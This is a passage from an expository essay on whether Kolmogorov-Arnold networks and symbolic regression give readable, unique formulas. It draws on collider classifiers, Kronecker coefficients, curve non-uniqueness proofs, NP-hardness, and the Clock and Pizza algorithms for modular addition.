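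The two sines are harder to read, but they are nearly the same function, because $-\sin(\theta-2.60)=\sin(\theta+0.54)$. They add up to about $2.2\sin(0.8\,\text{Age}+0.57)$, where age is in standard deviations from the mean. Within the range of the data, this curve rises and then levels off. The risk of heart disease is unlikely to follow a wave as age increases, so knowing that the function is a sine adds nothing to its plot.

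In general, a one-layer KAN computes $g=\sum_i\phi_i(x_i)$. Moving $x_i$ from $u$ to $v$ changes the score by $\phi_i(v)-\phi_i(u)$, so a reader can study each curve separately. With a hidden layer, the score is $g=\sum_j\Phi_j(h_j)$ with $h_j=\sum_i\phi_{ji}(x_i)$, and the effect of a small change in $x_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}=\sum_j\Phi_j'(h_j)\,\phi_{ji}'(x_i).$$

Every $h_j$ depends on all the inputs, so the effect of $x_i$ does too. The terms can also have opposite signs and partly cancel, so a steep curve in the first layer may have little effect on the result. To check this, a reader has to follow every path through the network. But if there is a single hidden node and its outer curve always rises, each inner curve still shows whether its input raises or lowers the score.

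### Sorting particle collisions

*KAN we improve on HEP classification tasks?* (Erdmann, Mausolf and Späh, 2024) compared one-layer and deeper KANs on simulated collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. The networks classified events as signal (a Higgs boson and a single top quark) or background (a Higgs boson and a pair of top quarks). Their inputs were 22 features of each event, such as the number of jets (sprays of particles).

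The one-layer network was 81.5% accurate, and its curves resembled log-likelihood ratios, which physicists already use. For a feature $x_i$, this ratio is

$$\ln\frac{p(x_i\mid\text{signal})}{p(x_i\mid\text{background})}.$$

Suppose 10% of signal events and 20% of background events have a certain number of jets. That jet count contributes $\ln 0.5\approx-0.69$ to the score, which is evidence for background. If the features are independent within each class, their probabilities multiply, so the logarithms add. If signal and background events are also equally common, the sum of the 22 log ratios is the best possible score, and a one-layer KAN can represent it exactly.

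The features were in fact correlated, so the curves did not match the ratios perfectly. If two features carry the same information, for example, adding both ratios would count it twice, and training has to correct for this. A sum of separate curves also cannot use differences in how features correlate. The momentum of the photon pair, for instance, has almost the same distribution in both classes but correlates differently with other features.

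The deeper networks were about 1.5 percentage points more accurate, and Erdmann and colleagues call the loss from using small KANs moderate. When the networks are set to keep 70% of the signal, however, the readable one-layer KAN lets through a third more background than a 22–45–1 KAN, one background event in 11.4 compared with one in 15.2.

The 22–45–1 network has $22\times45+45=1{,}035$ curves, and Erdmann and colleagues found it difficult to interpret. Even a 22–3–1 network was less clear than the one-layer version. It has three different curves for each feature, and none of the plotted curves looked like the log-likelihood ratio. They did not convert any of the networks into formulas.

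### How the formula grows

In a formula from a deep KAN, the expression for a hidden node appears again wherever a later node uses it. The table gives the number of named functions for a KAN with eight inputs and five nodes in each hidden layer, assuming pruning removes nothing and every curve becomes one named function.

| Shape | Edge functions | Named functions in the written-out formula |
|---|---|---|
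| [8,1] | 8 | 8 |
| [8,5,1] | 45 | 45 |
| [8,5,5,1] | 70 | 230 |
| [8,5,5,5,1] | 95 | 1,155 |

Each additional layer adds 25 curves to the network but makes the formula about five times as long. The writer can avoid repeating expressions by defining a symbol for each hidden node, but the reader then has to keep track of up to 15 intermediate quantities with no obvious meaning.

A classifier with several outputs also produces a longer result. Without pruning, the mushroom classifier becomes two formulas with 216 named functions each. Tran and colleagues also built their classifiers as circuits on a programmable chip. Each MLP needed 17 of the chip's arithmetic blocks. The formulas needed 120 for Moons and 16,299 for the mushrooms, and the mushroom design was too large for any of their boards. On an ordinary computer, the mushroom KAN processed the dataset in 0.57 seconds and the formulas took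 75 minutes, although the software that evaluated them may account for some of the difference.

*KQML-Liver* (2026) presents formulas as needing little computing power, an advantage that would let clinicians use one from its liver-disease classifier with minimal resources. That is reasonable for a formula as short as the heart one, but the mushroom results show that not all formulas from KANs are so easy to compute.

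Pruning shortens the formulas, but often not enough. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) extracted formulas from pruned KANs with two hidden layers and counted every variable, constant and operation in them. The true formula for calculating a pendulum's position from two angles has 6 such elements. The KAN formulas had 102 on average, while those PySR produced from an ordinary network had about 11. The KAN version was slightly more accurate on three of the four tasks. The paper attributes the extra length to the constants that symbolification adds to each curve and the difficulty of tuning the pruning, and does not conclude that KANs are inherently inferior.

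A larger network can still give a short formula. In *Forecasting VIX using interpretable Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2025), wider and deeper KANs trained to predict VIX, a measure of expected stock-market volatility, still learned mostly straight lines. A straight line applied to a sum of straight lines is also a sum of straight lines, so the formula simplified to a short linear one.

### Kronecker coefficients: a short formula with a ceiling

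Kronecker coefficients come from the study of symmetry. A partition of $n$ is a way to write $n$ as a sum of positive whole numbers, such as 3 + 2 + 1 for $n=6$. Each partition corresponds to one basic way of representing the rearrangements of $n$ objects by matrices. Combining two of these basic representations gives a representation that splits into basic ones, and the Kronecker coefficient counts how many times a given third basic representation appears. For $n=3$, combining the representation for 2 + 1 with itself gives each of the three basic representations once, so all three coefficients are 1.

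Mathematicians have looked for a general counting rule for Kronecker coefficients since 1938, and even deciding whether a coefficient is zero is NP-hard. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Kronecker Coefficients*, Butbaia, Lee and Ruehle (2025) trained several models to decide this from the three partitions that index each coefficient.

Their simplest input was a single number $b$, which Lee had found in earlier work. Each partition gets a value from 0 to 100, based on how much it differs from the other partitions of $n$, and $b$ is the sum of the values for the three partitions. For $n=6$, the partition 3 + 2 + 1 has the value 0, and the two extremes, 6 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, have the value 100.

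A [1,1] KAN, which is just one spline, reached an accuracy in the low to mid 80s per cent. The curve fell steadily and crossed zero near the mean $m$ of $b$, so Butbaia and colleagues replaced it with a straight line:

$$F(b)=\sigma(-b+m),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The formula predicts a nonzero coefficient whenever $b$ is below average, and it is right in just over 80% of cases. For comparison, 67% of the coefficients are nonzero at $n=14$, so always guessing "nonzero" would be right 67% of the time. Ordinary logistic regression on $b$ did as well as the KAN.

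They also trained an MLP on $b$ and ran PySR on it, which returned

$$\left[\cos\left(\sqrt{\cos\left(\sin(\log b^2)^2\right)}+\cos(\log b)\right)\right]^3.$$

This formula predicts a nonzero coefficient when its value is at least ½. It is about 83% accurate because it crosses ½ near $b=80$, close to the best boundary. But at $b=5$ it gives 0.19 and so predicts zero, even though nonzero coefficients are most certain when $b$ is small. For $n=18$ and $n=20$, every triple of partitions with $b$ below 43 has a nonzero coefficient. This mistake isn't apparent from the accuracy score, probably because very few triples have such a low $b$.

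No formula in $b$ alone can do much better, since $b$ determines the answer in only about 85% of cases. With the full partitions for $n=12$, a KAN with one hidden layer reached 83% and one with two hidden layers reached 89%. A transformer reached 99.4%. The short formula summarises what can be inferred about the coefficients from $b$, but it omits most of what the transformer learned. Butbaia and colleagues leave explaining the transformer to future work.

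### Plots instead of formulas

Defenders of KANs can reply that a formula is unnecessary because the plotted curves already explain the network. Erdmann and colleagues consider these plots an advantage over MLPs. Almodóvar and colleagues rely on them where the formula is too complex to read, in a model of hospital patients with diabetes.

The reply works well for the one-layer collision network, where a physicist can see which values of a feature count as evidence for the signal and can check the curve against the log-likelihood ratio. The single curve for the Kronecker coefficients is far more informative than the nested cosines. In the knot classifier, edge strength was enough to identify the three useful inputs.

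It is much less convincing for deeper networks. A plot of one of the 1,035 curves in the 22–45–1 network doesn't show what the next layer does to its output. The plots work best for models that only add curves, and such models are older than the recent interest in KANs. Almodóvar and colleagues took the idea from neural additive models, which use a small MLP for each input.

A poor model can also have clear plots. On the diabetes data, the additive KAN had an AUC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Its plots show how insulin and age affect its predictions, but those predictions are barely better than chance, so the plots reveal very little about the patients.

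Plots can also mislead readers about which inputs matter in general. In the Kronecker study, the KANs relied mostly on the first half of each partition, while an MLP relied on the first few and last few numbers. Either set gives accuracy in the mid-80s, because the numbers in a partition constrain each other. The strong edges in a plot therefore show which inputs one particular network uses, and another network may do equally well with different ones.

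### Image and language models

The classifiers in these studies have at most a few dozen inputs, and each input has a meaning. Image and text models have far more inputs, and a single pixel means little by itself. A KAN layer with 1,536 inputs and 1,536 outputs, the width of the small language model in the earlier distillation experiments, would have about 2.4 million curves. *Fully Kolmogorov-Arnold Deep Model in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) argues that stacking many standard KAN layers is practically impossible, even if nobody needs to read them, because they need too much memory and are hard to train.

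Formulas can perform the last step of an image classifier. In one test in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, each image shows two handwritten digits, and the target is the result of adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing them. A large pre-trained network turns the image into a list of numbers, and a smaller network uses that list to estimate the two digits. A selector network then chooses one of several formulas to calculate the answer. A person can read and check the formulas, but the formulas don't show how the networks recognise a 7 or why the selector chose multiplication.

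The distillation experiments replaced individual layers of a language model with formulas, but only after compressing the layers' inputs and outputs, and the model's predictions got worse. Neither approach has produced a readable formula for a whole image or language model.

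## Why one function can yield many formulas

Training data determine a function's values at certain points, up to noise. Different sets of internal curves in a KAN can produce exactly the same values, and different formulas can produce nearly the same values. Training with a new seed or a wider network can therefore lead to a different formula that fits just as well. Similarly, two KANs of different sizes both reproduced the attractor of the Ikeda map.

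### Moving a constant or a factor

A [2,1,1] KAN can compute the distance $\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$ with the inner curves $x^2$ and $y^2$ and the outer curve $\sqrt h$. At $x=3$ and $y=4$ the hidden node adds 9 and 16, and the output is $\sqrt{25}=5$. Two changes leave every output as it was:

- *Shift.* Add 10 to the curve for $x$ and change the outer curve to $\sqrt{h-10}$. The node now adds 19 and 16, and the output is $\sqrt{35-10}=5$.
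- *Scale.* Double both inner curves and change the outer curve to $\sqrt{h/2}$. The node adds 18 and 32, and the output is $\sqrt{50/2}=5$.

The factor can also be negative. With $-x^2$, $-y^2$ and $\sqrt{-h}$, the output is still 5, but the plot for $x$ is now a parabola that opens downwards. Someone who saw only that plot would conclude that moving $x$ away from zero reduces the distance.

These changes do little harm to a finished formula because the constants cancel, but they make individual curves from two training runs harder to compare.

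### When the curves are unique

Centring the curves does not fully remove the ambiguity, as Liu, Chatzi and Lai (2025) prove in *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov–Arnold Network Regression Estimators*. Centring means shifting each inner curve so that its average is zero, and doing the same for the outer curve over the values it receives. This rules out further shifts but not rescaling, because a centred curve such as $x^2-\frac13$ on the range from 0 to 1 still averages zero after doubling.

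They give two further counterexamples. With a single input, the same function can be split between the inner and outer curves in many ways. For example, $x^6$ is both the cube of $x^2$ and the square of $x^3$, and centring does not rule out either. With two hidden nodes whose outer curves are straight lines, only the sum of the two inner curves for $x$ matters. One inner curve can be $\sin(2\pi x)$ and the other $x^2-\frac13-\sin(2\pi x)$. The sines cancel in the sum, so the sine in the first plot is not part of the function. A penalty on the size of the curves discourages such cancelling pairs, but the choice of formula then depends on the penalty rather than the data.

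For a single hidden node, Liu, Chatzi and Lai also have a positive result. The curves are unique apart from shifts and a common scale if

- there are at least two inputs,
- all the curves are continuous,
- at least two of the inner curves are not constant, and
- the outer curve always rises or always falls over the values it receives.

Centring the curves and fixing their overall size then leaves only a choice of sign.

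The proof starts from two such networks that compute the same function. Since the outer curves never turn back, one can undo them, so the sum in the second network is some function $H$ of the sum in the first. Let $u$ and $v$ be the first network's inner curves for $x$ and $y$. Two values of $x$ with the same $u$ must also give the same value on the second network's curve for $x$, so that curve depends only on $u$. The same holds for $y$ and $v$, and therefore

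$$H(u+v)=A(u)+B(v).$$

Raising $u$ by a fixed amount, such as 0.1, changes the right-hand side by an amount that doesn't depend on $v$. Changing $v$ changes $H$'s starting point, so $H$ must rise by the same amount from every starting point. A continuous function that does this is a straight line, so the only remaining freedom is a shift and a scale.

This explains part of the success of the toy example $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$. The function has two inputs, and its outer function, the exponential, always rises. Any [2,1,1] KAN that fits it exactly with an outer curve that also always rises must therefore contain a shifted and scaled sine and parabola. The rapidity formula for adding velocities also meets the conditions, but the pruned KAN in the original velocity experiment had two hidden nodes, so the result does not apply to it.

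Liu, Chatzi and Lai leave networks with several hidden nodes open. They say that an extension would have to rule out cases where the sums at different nodes are linear functions of each other. That can't be sufficient. If $x$ lies between 1 and 2 and $y$ between 0 and 1, then

$$xy=\frac{(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2}{4}=\frac{(2x+y)^2-(2x-y)^2}{8}.$$

In both versions, the squares receive only nonnegative numbers, so the outer curves are monotonic, and neither sum is a linear function of the other. But no shift or common scale turns $x+y$ into $2x+y$. Replacing the 2 with any larger number and adjusting the denominator gives another network for the same product.

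Changing the architecture can produce still more formulas. Schoots and colleagues also prove that a KAN whose curves consist of straight segments can be converted into a ReLU network of bounded size. For a two-layer KAN of width 5 with ten segments per curve, their bound gives a three-layer ReLU network of width 250. Converting that network back gives a three-layer KAN of width 250 in which no curve bends more than once. All three networks compute the same function, but their plots would look almost completely different.

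### Why the fit can converge when the curves do not

Liu, Chatzi and Lai also prove that the best-fitting KAN approaches the true function as the number of data points $n$ grows. The mean squared error falls at least as fast as a constant times

$$\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{2r/(2r+1)},$$

where $r$ measures how smooth the one-variable functions are. For $r=2$, and ignoring the logarithm, ten times as much data reduces the bound by a factor of about 6. The number of inputs doesn't affect the exponent. In their simulations, the error kept falling steeply even with 20 inputs, where a method that averages over neighbouring points hardly improved at all. The theorem assumes that the true function has the form of a KAN with a fixed number of units, and in most of the simulations the researchers gave the network the matching structure.

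None of this guarantees that the individual curves converge. As $n$ grows, the best fit could alternate between an inner curve $\psi$ and its mirror image $-\psi$, with the outer curve reversed to match, so that the predictions converge but the inner curve does not. Fixing the sign would easily solve this case. The cancelling sines and the family of product networks are more serious, because the data give no reason to prefer one version over another.

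### Formulas that nearly agree

More than one formula can describe a curve, even when the curve is uniquely determined. On the range from −0.5 to 0.5, the difference between $\sin x$ and $x-x^3/6$ is largest at the two ends, where it is only 0.00026. If 1,000 evenly spaced measurements of $\sin x$ each have random (Gaussian) noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the sine has a smaller squared error than the cubic in only about 55% of experiments.

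The table shows how many measurements it takes for the sine to win 95% of the time.

| Position of the measurements | Typical gap between the formulas | Measurements needed |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.00008 | about 177,000 |
| All at $x=0.5$ | 0.00026 | about 16,000 |
| All at $x=1$ | 0.0081 | 17 |
| All at $x=2$ | 0.24 | 1 |

Extending the range helps far more than collecting more data within the existing range. If the range can't be extended, it still helps to measure where the candidates disagree most. Measuring at only one point is a good way to choose between two formulas already on the Pareto front, though it would be a poor way to discover one.

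The table understates how hard it is to distinguish the sine from a cubic, because it keeps the cubic's coefficients fixed, whereas a real search would fit them to the data. On the original range, the best cubic is typically about eight times closer to the sine than the fixed one, so the evenly spread experiment would need roughly sixty times as many measurements to tell them apart.

Curves inside a network have the same problem, and there the researcher can't choose the range directly. The sums that reach an outer curve often leave parts of its grid with little or no data. Liu, Chatzi and Lai normally limit the size of the curves for this reason. When they removed the limits from a network with too many grid points for its 400 data points, the error against the true function rose by a median factor of 18 over three runs, but in one of those runs the training error fell from 0.049 to 0.017.

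### What the library allows

The choice between near-equal formulas also depends on which of them the search can construct. *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) defines the search space as every formula that can be built from the functions, variables and constants in the library. A library containing addition, subtraction, multiplication, the variables and the constants 1 and −1 can produce only polynomials with whole-number coefficients. This excludes both the sine and $x-x^3/6$, because the coefficient −1/6 is not a whole number.

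A larger library has the opposite problem. If it allows the slow sines that looked like straight lines in earlier examples, no finite set of noisy measurements on a bounded range can rule out all of them.

### How hard is the search?

Virgolin and Pissis prove that symbolic regression is NP-hard by showing that it contains a known hard problem, the unbounded subset sum. That problem is to decide whether one can reach a target exactly by adding whole numbers from a given list, using each as often as one likes. With 6, 9 and 20, for example, one can reach 44 but not 43.

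The proof turns this into symbolic regression by using a single data point, with inputs $x_1=6$, $x_2=9$ and $x_3=20$ and output 44, and a library that contains only the plus sign and the variables. Every formula is then a sum such as $x_1+x_1+x_3$, and a formula with zero error exists exactly when the target is reachable. A program that always found the best formula quickly would therefore solve every subset-sum problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Allowing a free constant doesn't make the problem easier, because adding a second data point where all the inputs and the output are zero forces the constant to be zero. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) later gave another proof, based on a hard problem about finding trees in a graph.

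This is a worst-case result, and the instances in the proof look nothing like a physics dataset, which has many data points that follow a short formula. Even subset-sum problems are easy when the numbers are small, since a program can fill in a table of reachable totals. Programs such as AI Feynman do well on textbook equations because those equations have symmetries and split into parts. But unless the common belief is wrong, the theorem rules out a fast method guaranteed to find the best formula for every dataset, so a failed search is weak evidence that no good formula exists.

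Several formulas can fit the same data, which NP-hardness also doesn't explain. In the example above, $4x_1+x_3$ and $x_1+2x_2+x_3$ both give 44. A perfect search would find both, and their length would be the only basis for choosing between them.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Networks can also compute the same function by different internal steps. The best-known example is modular addition, which gives the remainder of $a+b$ after division by a fixed number $p$. On a clock face $p$ is 12, so $8+6$ gives 2.

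In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer does this. The network places each number on a circle, adds the two angles and reads off the result. In the example, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°, which add up to 420°. That is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Clock algorithm and describes a second one, the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average of the points for 8 and 6 lies inside the circle in the direction of 210°, and doubling that angle gives 420° again.

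The difference shows up in the scores that the network gives each possible answer $c$. For a circle on which neighbouring numbers are an angle $w$ apart, the scores are

$$\text{Clock: }\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),\qquad\text{Pizza: }\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

Both scores are highest at the right answer, but the Pizza score shrinks when $a$ and $b$ are far apart on the circle. It falls to zero when they are opposite each other, like 1 and 7 on a clock face, because their average is the centre. The networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different spacings.

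Zhong and colleagues trained networks with $p=59$, including one whose attention layer, which combines information from the two inputs, was fixed in advance. When they isolated single circles in that network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. They also measured how much the score of the correct answer depends on $a-b$, on a scale from 0 (it depends only on $a-b$) to 1 (it doesn't depend on $a-b$). The result was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. They ran every possible input to check that the network doubles the angle, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that this doesn't show how the layer does it.

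Symbolic regression on the answers alone would recover $(a+b)\bmod p$ from both networks. This formula would exactly match both the law and the networks' answers, but it would give no information about which algorithm either network uses.

### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two ways to carry out one general algorithm. It compares both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. For instance, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13 is 10. In this account, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of numbers that are close together on one circle, and only the right answer is in every set.

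Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and say that the Clock does not occur naturally. They downloaded two trained models from the Clock and Pizza study and examined the values entering the first layer of neurons after attention. In both models, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the disc expected from averaging.

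This is strong evidence that the networks share an early step. The difference between 0.17 and 0.85 in the outputs remains, so the later steps may still differ. Part of the disagreement is about how detailed a description should be before two procedures count as different.

The problem also arises outside arithmetic. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained MLPs on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found several subnetworks that reproduced a network's behaviour, several interpretations of a single subnetwork, and several algorithms that matched the same network's internal steps.

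### Testing for a shared interpretation

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes a test meant to establish whether two networks work in the same way, without first working out how either one works. The test makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks whether a network's internal values are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Two sets of values are close if a linear transformation can turn one into the other. The score is 1 if the variant is closer only half the time, and 0 if it is always closer.

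The researchers tried this on six hand-written programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four of the programs sort the list and two count. They made 100 transformers for each program, all at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks with the same program had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The test separated networks that could not be told apart by accuracy, and its scores also showed that some programs are more alike than others.

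In a second experiment, they compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on identifying which person in a sentence receives something. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different mechanisms. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. The researchers already knew from those studies which parts of the models they could alter safely. For a new task, someone would have to find that out first.

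Sun and Toneva tested only transformers, but the product example suggests how their measure of closeness would treat KANs. A network with hidden values $x+y$ and $x-y$ would count as close to one with $2x+y$ and $2x-y$, because a linear transformation turns the first pair into the second. No linear transformation turns the first pair into $x+y$ and $x^2+y^2$, which a KAN can also use to compute $xy$. Whether this third network has a different interpretation depends partly on the definition of interpretation, and Sun and Toneva accept that the answer depends on the chosen level of detail.

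### What stays the same

Some properties belong to the function itself, so every exact formula for it has them. If changing a variable or swapping two inputs never changes the function's output, it won't change the output of any exact formula either. Separability is also a property of the function. The networks for $xy$ above all contain sums and squares, but each passes the mixed-derivative test for separate factors in $x$ and $y$.

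Formulas that only approximately agree often share these properties too. Both $\sin x$ and $x-x^3/6$ change sign when $x$ does, so a researcher can report that symmetry without deciding between them. In the knot example, several methods selected the same three variables but produced very different formulas. Internal structure can also recur even when it isn't logically necessary. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies of modular addition in which the learned numbers formed a circle.

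Testing for any of these properties requires suitable data. If one input determines another, as hypercharge determines isospin in the baryon decuplet, the data can't show which of them matters. A symmetry test needs data from both of the regions that the symmetry maps onto each other.
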